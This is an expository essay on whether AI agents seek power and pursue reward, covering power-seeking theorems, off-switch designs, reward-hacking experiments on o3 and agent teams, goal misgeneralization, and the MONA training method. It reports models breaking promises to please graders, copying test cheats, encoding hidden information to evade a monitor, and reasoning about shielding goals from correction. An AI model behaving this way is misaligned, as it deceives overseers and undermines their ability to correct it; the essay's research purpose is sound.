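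Bostrom's argument that an agent has reason to survive assumes a goal that extends into the future. An agent that cares only about the present step has no such reason, but one that discounts the future less severely may still have it. Suppose that launching a space probe costs 1 and brings back resources worth 2 a year later. With a yearly discount factor γ of 0.9, a launch gains 0.8. Discounting reduces both the cost and the benefit of a launch a million years from now to almost nothing today, but the agent will still make the launch when the time comes. Launching stops being worthwhile only if γ is below 0.5.

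A modest goal may not limit the agent either. Bostrom imagines one that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there really are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an exact maximizer will keep checking if no other action would increase its expected reward more. This conclusion assumes exact maximization and no penalty for using resources. If each check reduced the reward by a small fixed amount, the agent would eventually stop.

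### Three jobs or none

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into theorems about MDPs. The paper, published in its final form in 2021, defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the best total reward available from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent cannot change where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

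Suppose the workshop's program can either switch itself off forever or stay on and spend a day choosing whether to make bolts, nuts or screws from then on. If the daily reward for each of these four end states is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a POWER of 0.5, the average of one random number. The day of choice has a POWER of 0.75, the average of the highest of three, so staying on seeks power in this sense.

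Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. If γ is close to 1, the day spent choosing hardly matters, so switching off is best only in the 6 cases where it gets the reward of 4. Staying on is best in the other 18, or three quarters.

Turner and colleagues prove their general result by swapping rewards. In any order where switching off is best, exchanging its reward with the reward for bolts makes staying on best. Exchanging it with the reward for nuts or screws does the same, so each order that favors switching off corresponds to three that favor staying on. The theorems apply when the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, with the states relabeled. Then, for any fixed list of rewards, at least as many assignments of those rewards to states favor the action with more options as favor the other.

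In the limit as γ approaches 1, where only average reward matters, the copy needs to match only where the agent can end up in the long run. For lower values of γ, the timing has to match too. Here it does not, because switching off takes effect at once and the jobs start a day later. If the day of choice earns nothing, the count changes with γ:

| γ | Orders out of 24 in which staying on is best |
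|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 0 |

A program that heavily discounts future rewards may therefore prefer to switch off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) also mentions that heavy discounting can encourage shutdown.

Even with γ near 1, the action that leads to more POWER is not always the most likely to be best. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to three end states and another leads to only two of them. The first route has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is a detour for most reward functions and is best with a probability of only 1/3.

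### Does counting predict behavior?

Designers choose rewards deliberately. If the workshop's owner gives 0 for being off and a positive reward for every product, staying on is always best when γ is near 1. If the owner instead gives a negative reward for every working day and 0 for being off, switching off is always best. Gunter and colleagues describe an ideal agent of this second kind, from a 2016 paper by Jarryd Martin and others, that tries to shut itself down immediately. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to write a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

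The count also depends on how the modeler divides the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Suppose Dreamland gave the workshop's program nine end states. There would then be 12 end states in total, and one of the three jobs would have the highest reward in only a quarter of the possible orders. If the count predicts behavior, designers can make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If a sensible agent would see the nine Dreamland states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the original count of one against three is in doubt too.

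Real goals plausibly distinguish between jobs more than between ways of counting sheep, but the theorems do not establish which goals agents will have.

A different version of the example avoids the problem by letting the program stay on today and still switch off tomorrow. Staying on then offers three jobs as well as the option of switching off a day later. When γ is near 1, no reward function gives the program much reason to switch off today, however one counts the states.

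*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) develops this idea without an MDP. The agent maximizes expected utility in a finite decision tree and can have any utility function over the final outcomes, so there are no rewards at each step and no discount factor. If one branch offers every gamble available on another branch and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the branch with more gambles.

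More of a general resource such as money or computing power can have an even stronger effect. Suppose an agent can bring about whichever of three outcomes it chooses with probability 0.6, and the remaining probability is split equally between the other two. With more resources, the 0.6 rises to 0.9. Any agent that prefers some of the outcomes to others will want the resources. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, the resources raise its expected utility from 0.7 to 0.925. To get them, it would accept a risk of up to about 24% of ending up with the worst outcome.

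Tarsney says that real choices rarely fit these conditions, because most actions open some options and close others. He also compares branches after relabeling their outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do with states. Under this comparison, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the branch with more power as the one with less, but not always more likely. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may predict little, except about agents that have a chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

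### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner and colleagues caution that trained policies are rarely optimal and that many real tasks are only partially observable. They say their theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that policies are optimal. It requires only that a decision procedure be **retargetable**, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that leads to shutdown can be matched with three that lead to survival, with none shared, then at least three quarters of the settings that lead to either outcome lead to survival.

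Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game in which DQN scored nothing. Suppose a program is rewarded at the end for the items it holds. The first room contains a key, and another room contains a sword. If the key is worth more, a program that can explore only a few rooms may stay in the first one. If the two values are swapped, it leaves to get the sword. DQN is not retargetable in this way, because it never learns to leave the first room, whatever the reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

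However, their condition is broad enough to include a program that picks its end state at random. In the workshop example, such a program would stay on three quarters of the time without pursuing anything. Its behavior would satisfy the theorem, but it would not resist an owner who tried to unplug it.

According to a footnote in the same paper, RL does not necessarily produce a network that tries to maximize its reward. Reward changes the network during training, and the network may then behave differently in new situations. Turner has argued this point at length elsewhere, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats it as a general caution against drawing conclusions about trained policies from optimal ones.

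In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider an agent whose learned goal may differ from its training reward. They assume that the goal is drawn at random from all those under which the agent's behavior in training would have been optimal. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or continue. Because its training did not involve these new states, swapping their rewards gives another goal that fits the training equally well. If the agent can reach and keep returning to n suitable states, then avoiding shutdown is better under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals for which one option is better than the other. With three such states, this fraction is three quarters.

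In their model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the reward for another state repeatedly. That other state counts if the discounted number of visits to it is more than one. For a state that the agent first reaches on the fourth step and never leaves, this requires γ³/(1 − γ) > 1, or γ above about 0.68. The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent cannot return to any state it saw in training.

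The workshop does not meet the last condition. If its program avoided shutdown and went back to running the machine, it would return to the states "good" and "worn", whose rewards its training had already constrained. The assumption of a random goal is also doubtful. A network that learned to obey its owner in training may be more likely to obey in a new situation than to follow an arbitrary goal that fits the same data.

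### How much power would an agent seek?

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses instrumental convergence as part of a longer argument. In that argument, it becomes possible to build powerful agents that plan, and there are strong incentives to do so. Agents with the right goals are much harder to build than agents that only look acceptable. Some of the agents that only look acceptable seek power over people and eventually disempower humanity, which is a catastrophe. The theorems support at most one or two of these steps.

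Thorstad argues that even those steps need more than the theorems show. Even if power would help an agent achieve its goal, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone enough power to disempower everyone. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a country can seek power without destroying all its rivals.

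Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also finds only limited support for convergence. It shows that agents with random desires are biased toward choices that leave less to chance and toward keeping their desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping options open, but argues that disempowering people might close options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney quotes Gallow's objection that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, then power is useful by definition and the convergence claim is uninteresting. Tarsney replies that even simple results can be informative, since they cover survival and free information and show that an agent may take risks to gain power.

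*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that rational agents will tend to keep their goals. It argues that giving up a goal is not in itself a failure of instrumental rationality. This objection concerns what rationality requires and leaves open what a particular design will do.

### An agent that tests its own reward

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne give a more direct argument that an agent would seek too much power. They consider an agent that learns what produces its reward.

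Suppose the workshop's program gets its reward from a camera pointed at a screen that displays the day's earnings. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. Its reward may depend on the number on the screen, or on whatever number the camera sees. Holding a card in front of the camera would show which is right. The argument has six premises, which apply here as follows:

1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person, so it will think of both.
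2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and plans accordingly.
3. It has no strong built-in bias toward the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little.
5. An agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including taking lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat people in any contest that it is possible to win.

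The second and fourth premises depend on the horizon. Suppose the machine is good, the test leaves it idle for a day, and a successful card would give a reward of 20 a day from then on. At γ = 0.9, carrying on is worth 53.4. A failed test loses about 5.3 and a successful one gains about 147, so the test is worthwhile if the program assigns a probability of at least 3.5% to the hypothesis that only the camera matters. At γ = 0.5, a failed test loses 8 and a successful one gains 24, so the probability would have to be at least 25%.

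Once the agent controls its reward, its remaining aim is to keep that control. People might remove the card, and the agent could make this slightly less likely with more energy and better defenses. As with Bostrom's 32 paperclips, it has no natural stopping point. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent would compete with people for resources and probably win, with catastrophic results.

This gives the reason to seek extreme power that Thorstad demanded, but only for an agent that plans over a long horizon, chooses nearly the best plan, and aims to maximize its future reward. Turner's caution that trained networks may not pursue reward also applies here. The third premise is disputable too, because designers may find ways to bias the agent toward the intended hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues discuss designs that might avoid the problem, such as agents that imitate people or plan only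 a short way ahead.

Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell turned the argument into a policy proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024). They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a goal over a long horizon. They propose that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and control the resources needed to build them.

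They do not think safety tests would be enough. A capable agent might recognize a test and behave well until it ended, and a test that gave it a real chance to escape human control would itself be dangerous. Basing the rule on the agent's planning horizon makes sense if long-range planning is what makes interference worthwhile. But regulators would have to decide how long a horizon is too long, and a program trained on short episodes might still learn to plan further ahead.

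### Two ways to accept an off switch

MDPs usually represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, and the theorems about shutdown depend on that. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied temporary interruptions instead, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their example is a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or go outside to fetch more. Fetching is more important, so it earns more reward. But it often rains, and then a person has to stop the robot and carry it in, so the robot may learn to stay inside.

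Suppose a robot earns 6 for staying inside to sort, which ends the run. Going outside earns nothing at first, but fetching a box on the next step earns 10. A person interrupts half of these trips, which then earn nothing. With γ = 0.9, a method that learns from the actions the robot takes values going outside at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the robot stays in. Q-learning uses the best next action, even if the robot doesn't get to take it. It values going outside at 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot goes out.

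Orseau and Armstrong call an agent **safely interruptible** if interruptions do not change the policy it eventually learns. They prove that Q-learning has this property, provided that the interruptions still allow it to try every action in every state often enough. Gunter and colleagues explain that the key is to treat an interruption as part of the agent's behavior rather than the environment's. The result concerns long-run learning under a fixed reward and does not assume that the agent acts optimally from the start. It does not cover permanent shutdown, after which the agent can't try anything.

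In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a robot is considering an action and does not know whether it would benefit its owner. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the owner decide whether to switch it off. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. An owner who knows which case is true will allow the action only if it is worth 10, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

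The robot leaves the switch alone because it can learn something about its own goal from the owner's decision. It has less reason to do so if the owner makes mistakes or the robot becomes more confident. With the figures above, waiting is better as long as the owner decides wrongly less than 40% of the time. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, the owner's error rate has to be below 5%. The game has a single decision, so the horizon doesn't affect the result. It assumes that the robot maximizes expected utility exactly and that its utility is the owner's, which is the hardest part to achieve in practice.

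Gunter and colleagues ask whether an agent that shuts down in testing will still do so when its surroundings change slightly. Suppose every policy within some distance of optimal reaches a shutdown state in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar MDP, policies within half that distance of optimal take fewer than N + 1 steps, unless they "play dead". An agent plays dead by entering a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the MDP can create such a state, so the proof has to rule this behavior out separately.

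## Do language models trained on reward pursue reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument applies to an agent that aims to maximize its future reward. Whether any real system does this now matters in practice, because developers use reward to train language models that write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called **pretraining**, and then use RL to improve its answers.

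### One action or five hundred

An answer can be described as a decision process in which either the whole answer is one action or each token is an action. Tasks with tools, in which the model runs programs or searches files, extend the token-by-token description.

| | Whole answer as one action | One token per action | Task with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The prompt and the tokens so far | The task, the model's text so far and the tools' output |
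| Next state | None | The same text plus one token | The same text plus a token or a tool's output |
| Reward | The answer's score | Zero until the last token, then the score | Usually a score at the end |
| Episode | One step | One answer | One attempt at the task |
| γ | Has no effect | Usually 1 | Usually 1 |

The first two columns describe the same policy. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) writes the probability of an answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.36.

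The descriptions can also lead to the same training. A common family of methods, called **policy gradients**, adjusts the network's weights to raise the logarithm of an answer's probability, in proportion to the reward. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

log 0.36 = log 0.5 + log 0.8 + log 0.9

and an adjustment for the whole answer is the sum of adjustments for its tokens. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every token gets the same credit as the whole answer. With a lower γ, the first token of a 500-token answer would get less credit than the last. The token description also allows a trainer to estimate the value of a half-finished answer, or to reward separate steps of reasoning.

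When each token is an action, the state is Markov by construction, because the next state is the old text with one token added. A task with tools is partially observable, because the model receives the output of its commands but not the rest of the computer's state.

### Where the reward comes from

For most questions, nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers use human judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how they use people's preferences to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and then train the language model to give answers that score highly. In the usual reward model, the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one people will prefer. A one-point lead, for example, means a 73% chance of being preferred. The reward is therefore a prediction of approval, and people can approve of answers that are false or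 unhelpful.

OpenAI's o1 popularized models that reason at length before answering. According to *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later, and its developers published details of how to train such a model on checkable answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the checking.

One widely used method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same problem. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25. Training makes the first attempt, which beat the average, more likely and the others less likely. If all four fail, no attempt beats the average and the model learns nothing, much as DQN learned nothing from Montezuma's Revenge. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports this problem in training a model to reason in Japanese. Without an initial round of supervised training, an average of 58%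 of batches had no variation in reward. Giving partial credit for the right format and language, as well as credit for the right answer, gave the model more to learn from.

Long tasks need other changes, since some attempts take far longer than others. For *GLM-5* (2026), an open model, the Chinese company Z.ai separated the generation of attempts from the training so that neither has to wait for the other. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai trained a later version in a wide range of simulated workspaces and split the records of long attempts into compacted segments.

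In the standard diagram of reinforcement learning, the reward goes to the agent. In language model training, it usually goes to a separate program that uses it to change the model's weights, and the reward is not part of the model's input. After release, the weights are normally frozen and there is no reward. So a claim that the model pursues reward has to be a claim about what its network learned.

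### Reward as a cause of behavior

Alex Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorems with colleagues, disputes that claim in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward, and argues that RL does not generally produce such agents.

Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, which were probably about trash. The robot might later work out what the button does, but it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, so its training gives it no particular reason to press it. It may even have a reason not to, because rewarding itself for pressing the button would lead it to stop putting trash away.

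The mathematics of policy gradients fits this account. Reward enters only as a multiplier on changes to the weights, and it can't strengthen an action that the program never takes. The workshop's planning program edited its reward file because it calculated that this would increase its reward. A program trained by policy gradients would first have to make the edit by chance. If the chance is one in a million per attempt, the chance that it happens in 100,000 attempts is only about 10%. Turner adds that a real agent that tried everything, as the proof for Q-learning requires, would soon destroy itself.

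Turner argues that training can select models that get a lot of reward without selecting models that pursue it. He compares this to evolution, which selected for the spread of genes but produced people who mostly care about other things. If a program earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for seeking red objects as strongly as for seeking reward.

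The essay covers only some kinds of agent. Turner accepts that AIXI maximizes reward, because it is defined to do so, but doubts that real training produces agents that come close to AIXI. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms.

Pretraining raises a harder problem for Turner's argument. The robot starts out not knowing that a button exists, but a language model has already read about rewards, graders and hidden tests. It can therefore guess early in training what the grader will reward, and if the guess improves its score, training reinforces the guessing. Turner writes that he had not analyzed this case.

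The variety of training tasks matters too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue that working out what the grader wants is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. A habit of putting trash away, by contrast, helps in only one. Turner had considered this possibility and argued that training favors the rewarded activities just as strongly as it favors thinking about reward. That is true within each task, but it doesn't show which a network will learn more easily across thousands of tasks.

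Turner is right that the definition of RL does not make a trained policy a reward maximizer. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces one anyway. In a review posted below the essay, Olli Järviniemi agrees with the first point but thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely in practice.

### The coin at the end of the level

A trained agent can pursue something that is neither the reward nor the thing its designers rewarded. CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, dodges obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. The agents received a reward of 10, only for collecting the coin. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, they still dodged obstacles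 skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this **goal misgeneralization**. In a new environment, the agent gets little reward because it competently pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. To rule out incompetence, they require that the pursuit of some reward function explain the agent's behavior better than a fixed policy with no goal does. The reward was correct and the agent behaved correctly in training, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level.

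In another experiment, agents trained to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. In a third, agents collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then gave the agents twice as many keys as chests, which made the extra keys worthless. The agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, because they had come to pursue keys for their own sake.

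More varied training helps. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place on just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. But in the maze, agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading there until training varied the cheese's position over quite a large area.

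These results support Turner's view that reward can produce a goal other than reward. But a language model can consider its reward, which the CoinRun agents could not do because they had learned only from the pictures on the screen.

### What does cheating show?

**Reward hacking** is getting a high reward in a way that the designers do not want. A model asked to write a sorting program might write one that stores the expected test answers instead of sorting the input. This behavior alone does not show what the model's goal is, because the model might be seeking the grader's approval, treating "make the tests pass" as the task, or repeating a shortcut that training reinforced.

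Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the first possibility from the others by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models came from two points in the RL training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training.

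| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Without the documents, the late version broke its promise at about the 87% rate in the table, so learning that the grader rewards honesty caused most of the change.

To check whether the two copies had merely followed whichever authority the documents mentioned, Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. As RL went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Training changed their choices much less when the conflict was between two authorities that did not grade the work. In a separate experiment, the researchers used a copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had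 been trained to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

This is good evidence that RL can make a model's behavior depend on what it believes the grader will reward, but it doesn't show that the model is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it satisfies the grader only as a means to another goal, and their main experiment did not offer reward for leaving the task undone. In one hand-picked example that comes closer, a user asked for an odd number, but a note attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model satisfied the grader instead of the user.

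OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined o3's written reasoning during the same stage of training. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. It also wrote more often about rewards and possible monitoring, even in a test where the length of its reasoning barely changed.

Misaligned behavior did not always increase as the model reasoned more about reward. In one test, the model was asked for private answers to a survey and then for a copy to give to a safety board. The share of attempts with misaligned actions was high throughout and ended close to where it started. Successful reward hacking also remained very rare in training.

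Later safety training had mixed effects. In a test with an impossible coding task, the share of attempts that mentioned graders or oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

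Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on open reward hacking makes it misbehave more in other situations, which a narrow habit of passing tests would not easily explain. OpenAI tried some of the same evaluations on the o3 run and found none of this wider misbehavior, but that run had involved little successful hacking.

Cheating can also spread without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see their teammates' submissions in a shared record. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), the programming exercises contained a faulty test, and the instructions told agents not to bypass it but allowed them to report it.

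When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents also copied a cheat that was labeled "rejected". On new problems with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

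An agent that cared only about acceptance would have little reason to copy a rejected cheat, so imitation probably explains much of the copying. Acceptance still mattered, because nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled "accepted". The agents received no reward during the experiments, which were not designed to show how training had shaped the models. The models also behaved differently from one another. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

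The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar spread among agents proving theorems. The system automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, and agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs.

None of these studies fully explains why training makes a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) introduces a way to measure how much different training pressures contribute to such a change. The method could help test the competing explanations, which so far rest mostly on qualitative arguments.

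### Goals that outlast the episode

A model trained on separate episodes could still have goals that extend beyond the current one. The end of an episode limits which rewards affect training, but it doesn't limit what the network can represent or what goals it can have.

Suppose a program learns to run the workshop in four-day episodes. A repair pays for itself only from the fifth day, so training will discourage repairs. But training will not discourage a habit that doesn't reduce reward during those four days, such as leaving a note for next week's operator. A program whose goal extends to next week will earn the same reward as one whose goal doesn't, as long as the difference doesn't change how they run the machine. Similarly, the CoinRun agents' goal of going right didn't specify when to stop.

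A model that wants something it can achieve only after release has a reason to earn reward in training, so that its developers release it with that goal intact. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls such models "schemers" and contrasts them with "fitness-seekers", which want to do well in training and selection or want something closely tied to that. A mixture of unrelated motives could also produce the behavior that training rewards, and all three kinds of model could score equally well.

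Nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on the motive behind it, according to *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that the misalignment of current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking and that fitness-seekers are safer than schemers in many ways, though it calls its analysis inherently speculative. The argument shows that training permits goals beyond the episode, but not how common they are.

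Some models consider what happens after an episode. Højmark and Newman noticed this in GLM-5.3 while reviewing ordinary tests (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026). The model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect later models. In some cases, it reasoned that training could reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the tests did not mention training or future models.

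A model that pursued only the highest score in the current episode would have no reason to predict the next training update, so this reasoning is not simply the pursuit of reward. In the examples Højmark and Newman describe, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. They warn that the same reasoning could protect bad goals, because a misaligned model could behave well in training to avoid correction. Their best guess is that the reasoning developed from earlier reasoning about graders and reward.

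Other developers' models have shown similar reasoning. OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* includes cases in which a model's output included a request that trainers exclude it from training or give the attempt a negative reward, which is close to the opposite of maximizing reward. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 produced detailed reasoning about how GRPO reinforces behavior. Cam suggests removing descriptions of particular training environments and tests from pretraining text. Occasional passages like these are weak evidence of a lasting goal, but they show that episodic training does not confine a model's reasoning to the episode.

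### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers can still control how far ahead training itself looks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method for preventing reward hacks that take more than one step, such as first weakening a test and then passing it. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains each action only on its own reward, which is the same as setting γ to 0 between steps. An overseer then adds a second reward for how useful the action seems for the future:

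reward used in training = immediate reward + overseer's approval

In the workshop, running a worn machine earns 4 today and repairing it costs 5, so a program trained with γ at 0 would never repair. But the overseer can judge that a good machine tomorrow is worth 9.3 more than a worn one. With that approval added, a repair scores −5 + 9.3 = 4.3, which is more than 4, so the program learns to repair. Editing the reward file earns nothing today and gets no approval, so training does not reinforce it. If the program ever tried the edit under ordinary RL, the high rewards that followed would reinforce it.

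The approval must be a prediction that does not depend on what the action led to. Otherwise, a successful hack would raise the approval for the step that set it up. Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that ordinary RL gives an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the present state, reward and approval. A MONA agent can still have a reason to mislead the overseer about the present step.

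The MONA paper compared the method with ordinary RL in three settings. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, sometimes all with the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions. The setting was somewhat artificial because the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement.

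In the second, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then made decisions using only the rewritten text. The data were invented so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary RL, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and rarely triggered the monitor. Its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without nationality. With MONA, accuracy stayed at about the best level possible without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference.

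The third setting was a small grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then collected the reward twice. With MONA, the agent pushed in a single box. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to succeed, but at some intermediate planning horizons it still did well without the hack.

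The method failed when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by giving the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The model again learned to hide nationality in the application's tone, because the frozen copy could detect it there.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. A model can store the expected test answers in its code, or tell users what they want to hear, in a single action. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for an overseer to judge, and the model misses good strategies that the overseer would not recognize. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol at first looked like a mistake to top players, and a program trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend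 the method for current systems, where they think better monitoring should come first.

Limiting the training horizon does not guarantee that a model's goals are short-term. MONA removes RL's incentive for multi-step hacks, but a model may have other reasons to attempt them, for example because of the character its developers trained it to have.
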